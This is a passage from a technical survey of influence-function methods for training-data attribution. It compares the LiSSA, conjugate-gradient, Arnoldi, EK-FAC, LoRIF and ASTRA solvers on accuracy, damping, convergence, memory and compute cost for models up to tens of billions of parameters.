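Substituting δ = −εu and dividing by −ε turns this into

uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − η[(G + λI)uₜ₋₁ − g]

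which is the LiSSA recursion. Two runs with the same η and T therefore stop equally short in flat directions, and they would agree even if both were far from the solution. The comparison can reveal noise, programming errors or a failure of the quadratic approximation. To reveal truncation, the fine-tuning run would have to be much longer than the LiSSA run.

The PBRF results of Bae and colleagues may have a milder form of this problem, since they also trained their targets for a limited time and truncated their LiSSA runs. With scales between 10 and 500, stopping after 5,000 or 10,000 steps added damping of 0.001 to 0.1, while the nominal damping was 0.001 for most networks. The high correlations with the PBRF are reassuring, but they don't prove that LiSSA had converged in the flat directions.

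### Whether more accurate curvature gives better scores

An accurate solve is worth the computation only if better curvature leads to better attributions. Hong and colleagues tested this without an iterative solver, using networks small enough that they could invert every matrix in the comparison directly. They trained the networks, which had smooth tanh activations, on 1,617 handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels. For each setting, they retrained about 5,000 networks on random halves of the data to compute the LDS.

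They started with the full Hessian H and first replaced it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. They then treated each layer separately, which sets the curvature between layers to zero. Next, they replaced each layer's block with its EK-FAC approximation. Finally, they replaced EK-FAC with K-FAC, an older method that builds a layer's curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC uses the same eigenvectors as K-FAC but re-estimates the eigenvalues.

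The error of an approximate inverse was measured by multiplying training gradients by it and then by H, and checking how far the result was from the original gradients. Lower error generally went with a higher LDS. The full Hessian did about as well as G or better, followed by treating the layers separately, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

For a network with eight layers of 16 units, the table shows how much of the total rise in error, and how much of the total fall in LDS, came from each step:

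| Step | 10 epochs: error / LDS | 100 epochs: error / LDS | 1,000 epochs: error / LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| H to G | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0.04% / 5% |
| G to separate layers | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

The steps that added the most error were often not the ones that reduced accuracy the most. After 10 epochs, replacing H with G accounted for only 4% of the error but 72% of the drop in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the curvature between layers accounted for 8% of the error and almost half of the drop in LDS. A solver's residual can likewise be a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost.

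These results suggest that running LiSSA with G to convergence could improve on EK-FAC, because it would keep the curvature between layers that EK-FAC discards. After 1,000 epochs, the steps from G to EK-FAC accounted for 56% of the total loss in LDS, although the total was smaller by then because the methods had moved closer together. ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC and iterates towards the damped Gauss-Newton solution, also improved attribution accuracy.

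But LiSSA would need a λ of around 10⁻⁴ to resolve curvature as small as Hong and colleagues' cutoff, which is also 10⁻⁴. With that λ and a largest eigenvalue of 10, LiSSA would need about 460,000 steps to come within 1% of the solution in the flattest directions.

The result at 10 epochs also complicates the case for G. G is the right matrix for the PBRF, but the LDS measures how well influence estimates predict actual retraining, and the full Hessian predicted it better early in training. Hong and colleagues could keep the Hessian's negative eigenvalues only because they inverted the matrix directly.

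Greater depth lowered the LDS for every method in Hong and colleagues' experiments, including the full Hessian. This supports Basu and colleagues' finding that deeper networks are harder to attribute even with an exact solve. It also makes it seem more likely that Epifano and colleagues' null result came from using only the last layer. But all three experiments used tiny networks, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to transformers or larger models.

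Early evidence from language models is mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They then checked whether they could use influence scores to find the sentences that had taught the model that construction or fact. In their experience, EK-FAC didn't clearly improve attribution over K-FAC, so they used K-FAC. On the eight-layer digits networks, switching from K-FAC to EK-FAC accounted for 18% to 39% of the difference in LDS. The two tests differ in more than model size, because Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients before computing the curvature and looked for particular sentences instead of predicting the results of retraining.

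### When LiSSA loses to a dot product

In some published comparisons, LiSSA predicts the effects of training data less well than a plain dot product of gradients. Stopping LiSSA too early should not by itself make it much worse than the dot product, because truncation acts like extra damping. The scores of a short run therefore lie between those of the dot product and those of the damped inverse.

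The LDS often has a single peak as λ varies. Suppose it does, and that a dot product has an LDS of 0.20 and a truncated LiSSA run has 0.15. The truncated run must then be on the low-damping side of the peak, so running LiSSA to convergence, which lowers the effective damping, would reduce the LDS further. The remedy would be a larger λ, which would also make the solve faster.

Truncation alone therefore can't explain most cases where influence functions do much worse than a dot product. Negative curvature can explain them if LiSSA uses the ordinary Hessian and a direction along which it diverges dominates the scores.

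Sampling noise can also make influence scores correlate less well with retraining than a dot product, which has no such noise. If the noise has as much variance as the noise-free predictions, it divides their correlation with retraining by about √2. A correlation of 0.30 would fall to 0.21, below that of a dot product with a correlation of 0.25.

Some comparisons may also favour the dot product for reasons unrelated to the solver. A few training examples with very long gradients can dominate a ranking, so Sindlinger and colleagues scale the scores of every method to unit length. If a comparison scales only the dot product, turning it into a cosine similarity, it can't separate the effect of the scaling from that of the inverse Hessian.

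Klochkov and Liu recommend LiSSA mainly as a reference for checking faster methods, so a badly tuned run is especially misleading. Two runs with different random seeds can show how much of a poor result is due to noise. If their predictions correlate at ρ with each other and at r with retraining, averaging away all the noise would raise r to about r/√ρ. With r = 0.20 and ρ = 0.5, this limit is 0.28, so a larger batch or more repeats might be enough to beat a dot product that scores 0.25. With ρ = 0.98, the limit is barely above 0.20, and the cause must be the damping, the curvature matrix, the number of steps, or the formula itself.

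## Cost per query and the limits on model size

Longer runs, larger batches and more repeats can all make a solve more accurate, but they also add HVPs, which must be computed again for every new query. On a large model, the available compute limits how far these remedies can go.

### Counting the work

An attribution consists of a solve, which finds u for one query, and a scan, which takes the dot product of u with the gradient of each training example to be scored. If the training set has n examples and the user scores m of them, one query takes:

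| Part | Conjugate gradients, k steps | LiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| Solve | k × n HVPs | R × T × B HVPs |
| Scan | m gradients | m gradients |

Grosse and colleagues say CG is rarely used to compute influence functions for neural networks because every step needs the full dataset. Most language models see most of their training text about once, so pretraining takes roughly one gradient per sequence. One exact CG step takes one HVP per sequence, which is more computation than the entire training run. Exact CG is therefore impractical for language models, which leaves the option of running CG on a fixed subsample, and this introduces bias.

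LiSSA's solve uses only the batches it draws, so its length depends on the curvature and the damping, not on the training set size n. On a small dataset, the solve can still take more compute than scanning the training set. In Koh and Liang's MNIST test, the solve took 50,000 HVPs, while a scan takes 55,000 gradients, and each HVP takes more compute than a gradient.

Neither method stores anything that grows with n or T. Besides the weights, LiSSA keeps three parameter-sized vectors, or four if R is above 1, and CG keeps four. An HVP also needs memory for activations, the intermediate values that the backward pass reuses. This memory grows with the batch size and sequence length. Klochkov and Liu save some of it by using finite differences. Two of their three forward passes need only the network's outputs, so the program can discard the activations immediately.

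Training with the Adam optimiser also requires memory for the weights and three more vectors, since Adam stores a gradient and two running averages. A machine that can fine-tune all of a model's parameters with Adam therefore has roughly enough memory to run LiSSA on that model.

### A model with 7 billion parameters

This example uses a 7-billion-parameter language model, a LiSSA run of 1,000 steps with one 512-token sequence per step, and a scan of a million training sequences of the same length. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 7.2 trillion per sequence, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. A gradient requires one of each, so it takes as much compute as three forward passes. Klochkov and Liu's HVP uses three forward passes and one backward pass, which take as much compute as five forward passes.

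The solve then takes 5,000 forward-pass equivalents and the scan takes three million, or 600 times as many. If four Nvidia A100 processors together sustain 250 trillion operations per second, the solve takes 2.4 minutes and the scan takes 24 hours.

For a single query, then, the solver hardly matters to the total. But the gradient of a training example doesn't depend on the query, so one scan can serve many queries, while each query needs its own solve:

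| Queries | All solves | Shared scan | Solves as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 minutes | 24 hours | 0.2% |
| 100 | 4 hours | 24 hours | 14% |
| 600 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17 days | 24 hours | 94% |

These figures assume heavy damping. Klochkov and Liu recommend 1,000 steps for the original Llama 7B at λ = 5. At λ = 0.01, bringing the flattest directions within 1% of their solution would take about 740,000 steps, or 29 hours per query. The solve would then take longer than the scan, even for one query.

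Sharing a scan also requires memory, because the program has to compare each training gradient with every u before discarding it. In single precision, each u takes 28 gigabytes, so 100 queries need 2.8 terabytes. Saving gradients to disk doesn't help, since Grosse and colleagues found that loading them took longer than computing them again. Their solution, query batching, replaces each layer's part of u with a low-rank approximation, the product of two thin matrices. Rank 32 caused negligible error in the scores and let them keep hundreds of queries in memory. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 11,008, a typical size in a 7-billion-parameter model, rank 32 reduces storage 93-fold.

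They tested the compression on solutions from EK-FAC. LiSSA's solutions may compress less well, because every step adds the sampling noise of another sequence.

Scanning the training examples for a single query doesn't require computing their gradients. The dot product of u with a training gradient is the rate at which the loss on that example changes as the parameters move along u, so two forward passes can estimate it, with the parameters shifted slightly in opposite directions along u. This takes a third less computation than computing the gradient. However, every further query needs two more passes per example, so with two or more queries it is better to compute the gradients.

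### What grows with the model

The computation needed for an HVP or a gradient is proportional to the number of parameters, so a larger model slows the solve and the scan by the same factor. The solve also needs more steps if the largest eigenvalue is higher. Llama 7B has 5.4 times as many parameters as OPT 1.3B and twice its largest eigenvalue, so at the same damping a solve takes about 11 times as much computation. A solve for Mistral 7B, whose largest eigenvalue is seven times that of OPT, takes about 39 times as much computation as one for OPT.

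More hardware speeds up the scan much more than the solve. A thousand machines like the one above could finish the million-sequence scan in under two minutes. But the LiSSA steps have to run one after another, because each starts from the previous u. A larger batch can use more processors and reduces the noise, but the run still needs about the same number of steps.

Separate queries can run on separate machines. Solving several together on one machine saves at most a fifth of the computation. The queries can use the same batches and share the forward pass at the original weights, but each needs its own two forward passes at shifted weights and its own backward pass.

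The solver's settings also have to be tuned again for every new model, and it is hard to tell when they are right. In network training, a bad learning rate shows up in the validation loss, but here the residual can be small even when u has large errors in low-curvature directions. Trying five step sizes, then doubling the number of steps to check the best one, takes as much computation as seven runs and still yields scores for only one query.

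### Running times by architecture

Basu and colleagues measured how long it took to compute influence scores for one test image:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 141 | – |
| LeNet | 163 | 136 |
| VGG13 | 3,886 | 4,417 |
| VGG14 | 4,619 | 4,621 |
| ResNet-18 | 960 | 911 |
| ResNet-50 | 4,323 | 3,858 |

Their table gives no unit for the times, but seconds seem most likely, which would put the range at about two to 77 minutes. If the times were in minutes, the small CNN with 2,600 parameters would have taken over two hours, and VGG14 more than three days.

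Whatever the unit, the times aren't proportional to the number of parameters. LeNet has 17 times as many parameters as the small CNN but took only 15% longer on MNIST, probably because the fixed overhead of launching each step takes more time than the arithmetic in networks this small. ResNet-50 has a little over twice as many parameters as ResNet-18 but took more than four times as long on both datasets.

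Basu and colleagues say the solve takes the most computation of any step. This is consistent with the 7-billion-parameter example because MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the scan needs only 60,000 gradients. If an HVP takes as long as three gradients, a solve of 20,000 single-image HVPs takes as long as the scan. Processing one image at a time also uses a GPU poorly, while the scan can process images in large batches.

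### A speed-up of three to four orders of magnitude

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest published speed-up over LiSSA, a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Its method uses Arnoldi iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian, making each result orthogonal to the earlier ones. After 200 products, the resulting subspace contains good approximations of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The program keeps perhaps 10 or 100 of them and reuses them for every query. It reduces each gradient to its components along these eigenvectors, so multiplying by the inverse Hessian only requires dividing each component by its eigenvalue.

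The comparison with LiSSA used a convolutional network with 800,000 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST after 20% of the labels had been changed at random. The task was to find the mislabelled images by their self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss. Average precision measures how well the mislabelled images rank above the others, and 100 is perfect:

| Method | Scoring time (seconds) | Average precision |
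|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 4,900 | 95.0 |
| LiSSA, 100 steps, 10% of parameters | 32,300 | 94.8 |
| Arnoldi, 10 eigenvectors | 0.2 | 84.0 |
| Arnoldi, 100 eigenvectors | 1.9 | 92.9 |
| Random projection, 100 dimensions, no Hessian | 1.9 | 93.9 |

Self-influence is the worst case for LiSSA because every training example is its own query and needs its own solve. The scoring times also leave out the 353 seconds that Arnoldi needed to find the eigenvectors. Including that time, Arnoldi was about 14 times faster than ten-step LiSSA. If LiSSA scored around 6,000 images, each solve took 0.8 seconds, and Arnoldi would be faster overall only for more than about 430 queries. That threshold would be far lower if LiSSA were run to convergence.

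The two methods also compute different things. Arnoldi keeps the steepest directions and discards the rest, although the inverse Hessian gives the flattest directions the most weight. With two eigenvectors in the three-curvature example, Arnoldi would return u = (0.10, 0.99, 0), while the exact solution is (0.10, 0.99, 50).

Schioppa and colleagues justify discarding the flat directions with a bound on the error in the quadratic q. The error is at most half the largest discarded eigenvalue times the squared length of the solution. This bound can be large even when the eigenvalue is tiny, because a flat direction can make the solution very long. In the example, the bound is 25, almost as large as the magnitude of q's minimum, −25.6.

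The MNIST test can't show whether this matters, because a random projection that doesn't use the Hessian did slightly better than Arnoldi with 100 eigenvectors. Using the Hessian helped on machine translation, where 256 of the 4,096 sentence pairs in the test set had the wrong translation. With 20 dimensions, average precision was 54 for Arnoldi and 28 for random projection.

Arnoldi iteration scaled to a vision transformer with 300 million parameters, where the 200 Hessian-vector products took 15 hours on a four-core TPU. Grosse and colleagues cite this as the largest model to which anyone had applied influence functions before their own work. Memory makes it hard to go much further, because the iteration has to keep all 200 vectors until it has extracted the eigenvectors. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the vectors would take up 5.6 terabytes in single precision.

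### LiSSA against EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues compared LiSSA with EK-FAC on accuracy as well as time. They used two small regression datasets, three image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10) and a language model with 810 million parameters. To measure accuracy, they correlated the influence scores with the PBRF separately for each test example or query. The small-scale tests used ten test examples, each with scores for 500 random training examples, and the language model test used five queries.

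EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA on every task, and both were more accurate than gradient dot products. EK-FAC was also much faster over ten queries, even including the time to fit its approximation. The speedup is described as "orders of magnitude" in the abstract and, more cautiously, as "at least an order of magnitude" in the conclusion.

Part of the difference comes from how long LiSSA ran. It took as many steps as there were training examples, which is over 40,000 on MNIST. Koh and Liang found the most influential MNIST images for a logistic regression with a single run of 5,000 steps. A shorter run might have been accurate enough here too and would have narrowed the gap, but LiSSA would still have had to start again for every query.

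Most of the remaining difference between EK-FAC and LiSSA comes from the computation per query. EK-FAC stores the eigenvectors of each layer's two small matrices. To apply the inverse, it multiplies the query gradient by these eigenvectors, divides by the damped eigenvalues, and uses the eigenvectors again to transform the result back. For a 4,096-by-11,008 layer, this takes about as many operations as computing 20 gradients on 512-token sequences. The 1,000-step LiSSA run takes the equivalent of 1,667 such gradients, so EK-FAC needs about 80 times less computation per query once it has been fitted.

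EK-FAC needs at least as much extra memory as LiSSA. If a layer has M inputs and P outputs, its eigenvectors and eigenvalues take up M/P + P/M + 1 times as much space as its weights. That is 5.25 times for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, while LiSSA needs three extra vectors, each the size of the weights. Grosse and colleagues had to split each layer's two matrices into blocks to save space on their 52-billion-parameter model. They also limited the analysis to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain most of a transformer's parameters.

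### Searching less data or fewer layers

A user can also reduce the computation by scanning fewer sequences. Grosse and colleagues estimate that scanning an entire pretraining corpus would be as expensive as pretraining, which meant millions of dollars for the models of 2023. They therefore tried using TF-IDF to select the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. In the 7-billion-parameter example, this shortens the scan from 24 hours to 14 minutes.

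FastIF (Guo et al., 2021) also narrows the search in advance. According to Schioppa and colleagues, it scores only the query's nearest neighbours. It still needs a solve for each query, which takes up a larger share of the total time as the candidate set shrinks. With 1,000 candidates, the scan in the example takes 1.4 minutes and the solve takes 2.4 minutes.

If the filter misses an influential example, even an accurate solver can't recover it. This is a serious problem for large language models. Grosse and colleagues found that the top sequences for their 52-billion-parameter model were often related to the query by theme and shared few words with it. A word-based filter would miss many of these. Filtering also doesn't help someone who wants to find mislabelled examples across a whole dataset, because that requires a score for every example.

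Most of the experiments scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and shared the gradients between queries. For most queries, scanning about 5 million was estimated to be enough to find as many highly influential sequences as TF-IDF did.

Another common shortcut is to compute influence for the last layer only. This makes the vectors much smaller, and the program can run the rest of the network once and save the last layer's inputs for reuse at every solver step. But in the translation experiment, using only the last three decoder layers lowered Arnoldi's average precision from 54 to 29. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in language models was spread about evenly over the layers, with the more abstract relationships concentrated in the middle.

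Last-layer scores may be safer after fine-tuning. When Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and looked for mislabelled images, using more layers to compute the scores made the results slightly worse. This may be because fine-tuning changes the upper layers most, but they did not test that explanation.

### How impractical LiSSA is

Klochkov and Liu wrote that LiSSA is "often deemed impractical for large models" and argued against this view. They report that their code can run it on 7-billion-parameter language models using one machine with four A100s.

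In single precision, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model and three vectors of the same size take up 112 gigabytes. Four A100s have 160 or 320 gigabytes in total, depending on the version, which leaves room for the activations of one sequence. At λ = 5, a solve should take minutes. The estimate of 2.4 minutes is optimistic because a single short sequence doesn't keep four GPUs busy, but even at one second per step the solve would finish in 17 minutes.

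Schioppa and colleagues named memory as the major obstacle to using influence functions on large networks. By 2024, memory was no longer the major obstacle for a single query on a model of this size.

Being able to run LiSSA on a model does not mean that its scores will be accurate. Klochkov and Liu measured the curvature of two 7-billion-parameter models, but the influence scores in their main experiments come from two ResNets and OPT 1.3B. They also consider LiSSA feasible only with a large damping value. The average eigenvalue they measured for Llama 7B is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, so λ = 5 is almost 900,000 times the average curvature. At this damping, LiSSA corrects for the directions of highest curvature and treats nearly all the others alike.

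Grosse and colleagues set EK-FAC's damping to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer. A similar value for all of Llama would be about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. LiSSA would then need about 13 billion steps to bring the flattest directions within 1% of their solution. At 0.14 seconds per step, that would take almost 60 years. The comparison is rough because curvature varies between layers, but no plausible correction would make the run practical.

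So "impractical" is too strong for a few queries at heavy damping, but about right for thousands of queries or light damping. A 17-minute solve is also acceptable when LiSSA is used only to check faster methods.

### Reusable curvature on large models

As of 2026, researchers who trace the behaviour of large models to training data mostly compute a reusable approximation of the curvature and apply it to every query. Many also store the training gradients. A full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 28 gigabytes, so storing a million would require 28 petabytes. Methods such as TRAK, LoGRA and TrackStar therefore project each gradient to a much smaller vector first. The curvature matrix in the projected space is small enough to invert directly, at least one layer at a time. After a single pass over the training data, processing a new query requires only computing its gradient, multiplying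 by the stored inverse and taking dot products with the stored vectors.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, extended this approach to a 70-billion-parameter model, Apertus, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. They store each projected gradient as a product of two thin matrices and keep only the main directions of the curvature matrix. On GPT-2 small, they compared several methods for a batch of 487 queries:

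| Method | LDS | Time for all queries | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 0.394 | 20 hours | 2 GiB |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 287 seconds | 511 GiB |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 211 seconds | 575 GiB |
| Projected dot product, no curvature | 0.058 | 210 seconds | 575 GiB |

The curvature is clearly worth including here, because LoGRA's LDS is more than five times that of the dot product, although both use projections of the same size and take almost the same time. EK-FAC is the most accurate, but it recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries. The times for LoRIF and LoGRA leave out the initial pass over the training data, so their speed advantage over EK-FAC would be much smaller for someone with only one batch.

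On a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRIF answered 1,000 queries in 36 to 470 seconds, depending on how much it stored. At the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 LiSSA solves at λ = 5 would take 40 hours before any scan. On Apertus, LoRIF took about 14 minutes to answer 1,000 queries at its most accurate setting. Retraining a model of that size hundreds of times to compute an LDS is infeasible, so Li and colleagues took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measured the change in the probability of the query's answer. The probability rose by 0.39% with LoRIF's examples and 0.18% with LoGRA's. They did not test attribution to pretraining data at this scale.

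The main comparison leaves out both LiSSA and CG, and speed is only part of the reason. A method that inverts its matrix directly takes no longer at a small λ than at a large one, can't diverge, and needs no step size. Almost all of its work can also be divided among many machines. But it solves only an approximation of the intended system, because it leaves out curvature between layers or outside the projected space, and extra computation doesn't remove that error. Preconditioned solvers, the subject of the next section, start from a reusable curvature approximation and iterate to correct its error.

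Fitting a reusable curvature approximation saves time only if there are enough queries. When Kreer and colleagues tested the Pythia language models with 18 queries and 400 training sequences, fitting EK-FAC took so long that their sampling method was about 100 times faster for the largest models. On a small image classifier with about 2 million parameters, EK-FAC was about five times faster than sampling.

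The Pythia test did not include LiSSA, which might have needed less computation. The sampling method drew 2,000 sets of parameters and ran all 418 sequences through the model for each, a total of 836,000 forward passes. Eighteen LiSSA solves of 1,000 steps each, with one sequence per step, would take the equivalent of 90,000 forward passes. However, Kreer and colleagues measured influence on each answer token separately, and LiSSA would need a new solve for every token. With about ten tokens per answer, it would lose that advantage.

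## Preconditioning and variance reduction

LiSSA is slow mainly because it uses one step size for directions whose curvatures differ greatly. A preconditioner, an approximate inverse that the solver can apply quickly, gives each direction a step size suited to its curvature. Wang and colleagues used EK-FAC as the preconditioner in ASTRA. Variance reduction addresses a separate problem, the noise from sampled HVPs.

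### Rescaling each direction

Suppose that someone has estimated the three curvatures in the running example as 8, 1.25 and 0.02, when they are really 10, 1 and 0.01. Let P be the matrix of these estimates. The preconditioned recursion multiplies the residual by (P + λI)⁻¹ before taking a step:

uₜ = uₜ₋₁ + η(P + λI)⁻¹[g − (H + λI)uₜ₋₁]

Along a direction with true curvature μ and estimated curvature p, each step multiplies the error by 1 − η(μ + λ)/(p + λ). With λ = 0.01, the factors are:

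| Direction | True curvature + λ | Estimate + λ | Plain factor, η = 0.09 | Preconditioned factor, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 10.01 | 8.01 | 0.099 | −0.25 |
| Middle | 1.01 | 1.26 | 0.909 | 0.20 |
| Flat | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.998 | 0.33 |

The estimates are wrong by up to a factor of two, but preconditioning with them still reduces the condition number from 500 to 1.9. Starting from zero, the preconditioned recursion brings every entry within 1% of its exact value in five steps, while the plain recursion needs about 2,560.

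Unlike extra damping, preconditioning doesn't change the solution, because u stops changing only when the bracket is zero, and u then solves the original system. A poor P can still slow convergence or make the iteration diverge.

### The EK-FAC preconditioner

In a fully connected layer, the gradient of the weights on one example is the outer product of two vectors: the layer's inputs a and the gradient s at its outputs. The layer's exact block of the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. (The labels used to compute s have to come from the model's own predictions.)

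K-FAC averages aaᵀ and ssᵀ separately and then takes the Kronecker product of the two averages. One layer in Wang and colleagues' MNIST network has 512 inputs and 256 outputs, so its exact block has about 17 billion entries, while the two small matrices together have about 328,000. The Kronecker products of their eigenvectors are the eigenvectors of K-FAC's approximate block. EK-FAC keeps these eigenvectors but re-estimates each eigenvalue as the average squared gradient along its eigenvector, which is the true curvature in that direction.

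The eigenvectors are still approximate. EK-FAC ignores curvature between layers and treats a layer's inputs as independent of its output gradients. For convolutional layers, it also assumes that derivatives at different positions in the image are uncorrelated and that the statistics are the same at every position.

Even a small error in the eigenvectors can make the approximate inverse much less accurate. Suppose the approximate eigenvectors in the running example are tilted by 0.1 radians, about six degrees, in the plane of the steep and flat directions. The true curvature along the tilted flat direction is 0.11 instead of 0.01, because the direction now includes a little of the steep one. Applying the approximate inverse to g gives a flat entry of 9.1 instead of the correct 50. The preconditioned recursion removes this error in about 50 steps at η = 1. When many directions mix, η = 1 can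 make the recursion diverge, so a real network needs a smaller step size.

### ASTRA step by step

ASTRA fits EK-FAC once for each model, and then runs the following loop for each query:

```
u ← (P + λ′I)⁻¹ g
repeat T times:
    draw B training examples at random
    h ← (Gauss-Newton Hessian of the batch) × u
    u ← u + η (P + λ′I)⁻¹ (g − h − λu)
return u
```

The preconditioner can have its own damping λ′, but Wang and colleagues set it equal to λ. The first line gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer. One step of the loop from u = 0 with η = 1 would give the same result, because h and λu are both zero whatever the random batch, and the update reduces to u = (P + λI)⁻¹g. EK-FAC influence is therefore ASTRA with T = 0, and T determines how much computation goes into correcting it.

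The later steps depend on the batches, and preconditioning amplifies the batch noise in flat directions. In the earlier illustration, the curvature in the flat direction was randomly 0 or 0.02, and a long LiSSA run fluctuated around the correct value of 50 with a standard deviation of 0.75. With a perfect preconditioner, η = 1, and one example per step, the standard deviation rises to 29. Reducing η to 0.1 and averaging 56 examples per step lowers it to about 0.77, and the run then needs 44 steps.

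That adds up to about 2,500 single-example HVPs, almost the same as for plain LiSSA. In this example, preconditioning reduces the number of sequential steps but not the number of HVPs, which is still a large gain on hardware that processes a batch in parallel. A user who can accept more noise can also take larger preconditioned steps. Plain LiSSA can't, because the steepest direction limits its step size.

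### Attribution accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on two regression datasets (Concrete and Parkinsons), MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9 (a small residual network), and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. They also tested it on a version of FashionMNIST with 30% random labels, where they trained for only three epochs. The training sets had between 896 and 6,144 examples. Measuring the LDS took 10,000 training runs for each regression dataset and 5,000 for each image setting.

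ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting, and reached about 0.5 in many of them. Averaging the scores from several models trained with different random seeds often raised the LDS to 0.6. The largest improvement was on ResNet-9, where the ensembled ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes its two extra assumptions for convolutional layers, so it makes sense that correcting the curvature helped most on ResNet-9.

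On FashionMNIST, the advantage of accurate solves became much clearer after averaging over seeds. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that randomness in training had been the main limit on a single model's scores. A better solver can't remove that limit, and each model in an ensemble needs its own EK-FAC fit and solve.

ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same λ, so a difference in nominal damping doesn't explain the improvement. But λ came from the training schedule and may not have been the best value for either method. More damping can hide errors in approximate curvature, so tuning λ for EK-FAC might have narrowed the gap. Still, the direction of the result agrees with the direct inversions by Hong and colleagues.

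Wang and colleagues also applied ASTRA to SOURCE, which divides training into segments. They approximate a term in each segment with an iHVP, so three segments require three solves per query. SOURCE with ASTRA also beat SOURCE with EK-FAC in most settings. Another term in SOURCE describes how later training changes the effect of an example, but they found no evidence that approximating it more accurately helped.

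### Convergence and step sizes

Wang and colleagues compared the speed of the two solvers by running both on a single query with ten random seeds, for MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Concrete. They tried step sizes from 1 down to 0.00001 in powers of ten and kept the one that gave the lowest q near the end of the run. ASTRA's best step size was 0.01 on all four datasets, and it usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

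LiSSA's best step size varied from 0.01 to 1, and its LDS was very sensitive to step size. With the damping used in this test, the rule T ≈ 4.6/(ηλ) gives about 900 steps on MNIST, 8,800 on FashionMNIST, 27,000 on Concrete and 33,000 on CIFAR-10. ASTRA's advantage in steps is therefore modest on MNIST and very large on Concrete and CIFAR-10.

The main LDS experiments used different settings. On MNIST, ASTRA ran for 200 steps with η = 0.1λ, momentum of 0.9 and a step size that halved every 50 steps. This η is very conservative because the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned matrix is at most (μ₁ + λ)/λ. Without momentum or sampling noise, η = 0.1λ is therefore safe for any network with μ₁ + λ below 10, however poor the EK-FAC approximation is.

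If the printed step sizes apply to the update exactly as written, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs were too short to correct every direction. Momentum of 0.9 makes the steps about ten times as effective, so the effective step sizes on MNIST add up to about 0.49. Along a direction whose damped curvature is r times the EK-FAC estimate, the error is multiplied by about exp(−0.49r). Less than 1% of the error remains when EK-FAC's estimate is ten times too low, but 72% remains when it is 50% too high. The effective step sizes add up to only 0.13 on CIFAR-10, but to about 30 on GPT-2, which is enough for nearly complete convergence.

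On this reading, ASTRA's improvement on the image datasets came mostly from directions where EK-FAC had badly underestimated the curvature. EK-FAC makes u too large in those directions, which can easily distort a ranking. If so, longer runs might have improved the scores further.

### Cost on larger models

The largest model in these tests was GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, and the scores covered only its MLP layers. The extra computation for larger models can only be estimated. The GPT-2 run used 300 steps with 16 sequences each. With the same settings, each step on the 7-billion-parameter model from the previous section would take about as much computation as 140 forward passes, with 80 for the HVPs and 60 for applying EK-FAC. The whole solve would take about 20 minutes on the same four processors, compared with 24 hours to scan a million training sequences.

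The correction would therefore add little to the total for a single query, but for about 70 queries it would take as long as the scan. The estimate assumes that 300 steps are enough for the larger model, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

If EK-FAC is not already in use, fitting it takes additional computation. The program makes a backward pass over the data to collect the two averages for each layer, computes the eigenvectors, and then makes another pass to re-estimate the eigenvalues. If all layers have the same width, finding the eigenvectors takes a number of operations proportional to P^1.5, where P is the number of parameters, compared with P^3 for the full matrix.

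ASTRA also needs memory for EK-FAC and the solver's vectors. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the weights, the EK-FAC factors and four vectors (u, g, h and the momentum) take up roughly 240 gigabytes in single precision. That fits on four A100s only if they have 80 gigabytes each.

A better solver doesn't make the scan any faster, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Variance reduction

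Preconditioning leaves the sampling noise in place, so a run with a constant step size never settles completely. SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient) removes this noise by correcting each sampled product with a stored exact one. At the start of each epoch, it saves the current estimate as ũ and computes Hũ over the full training set. It then draws one example i at a time and updates

uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − η[Hᵢ(uₜ₋₁ − ũ) + Hũ + λuₜ₋₁ − g]

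The bracket has the exact gradient of q as its expected value. Its noise is (Hᵢ − H)(uₜ₋₁ − ũ), which goes to zero as uₜ₋₁ and ũ approach the solution. In LiSSA, the corresponding noise is (Hᵢ − H)uₜ₋₁, which stays large if the solution has a large norm.

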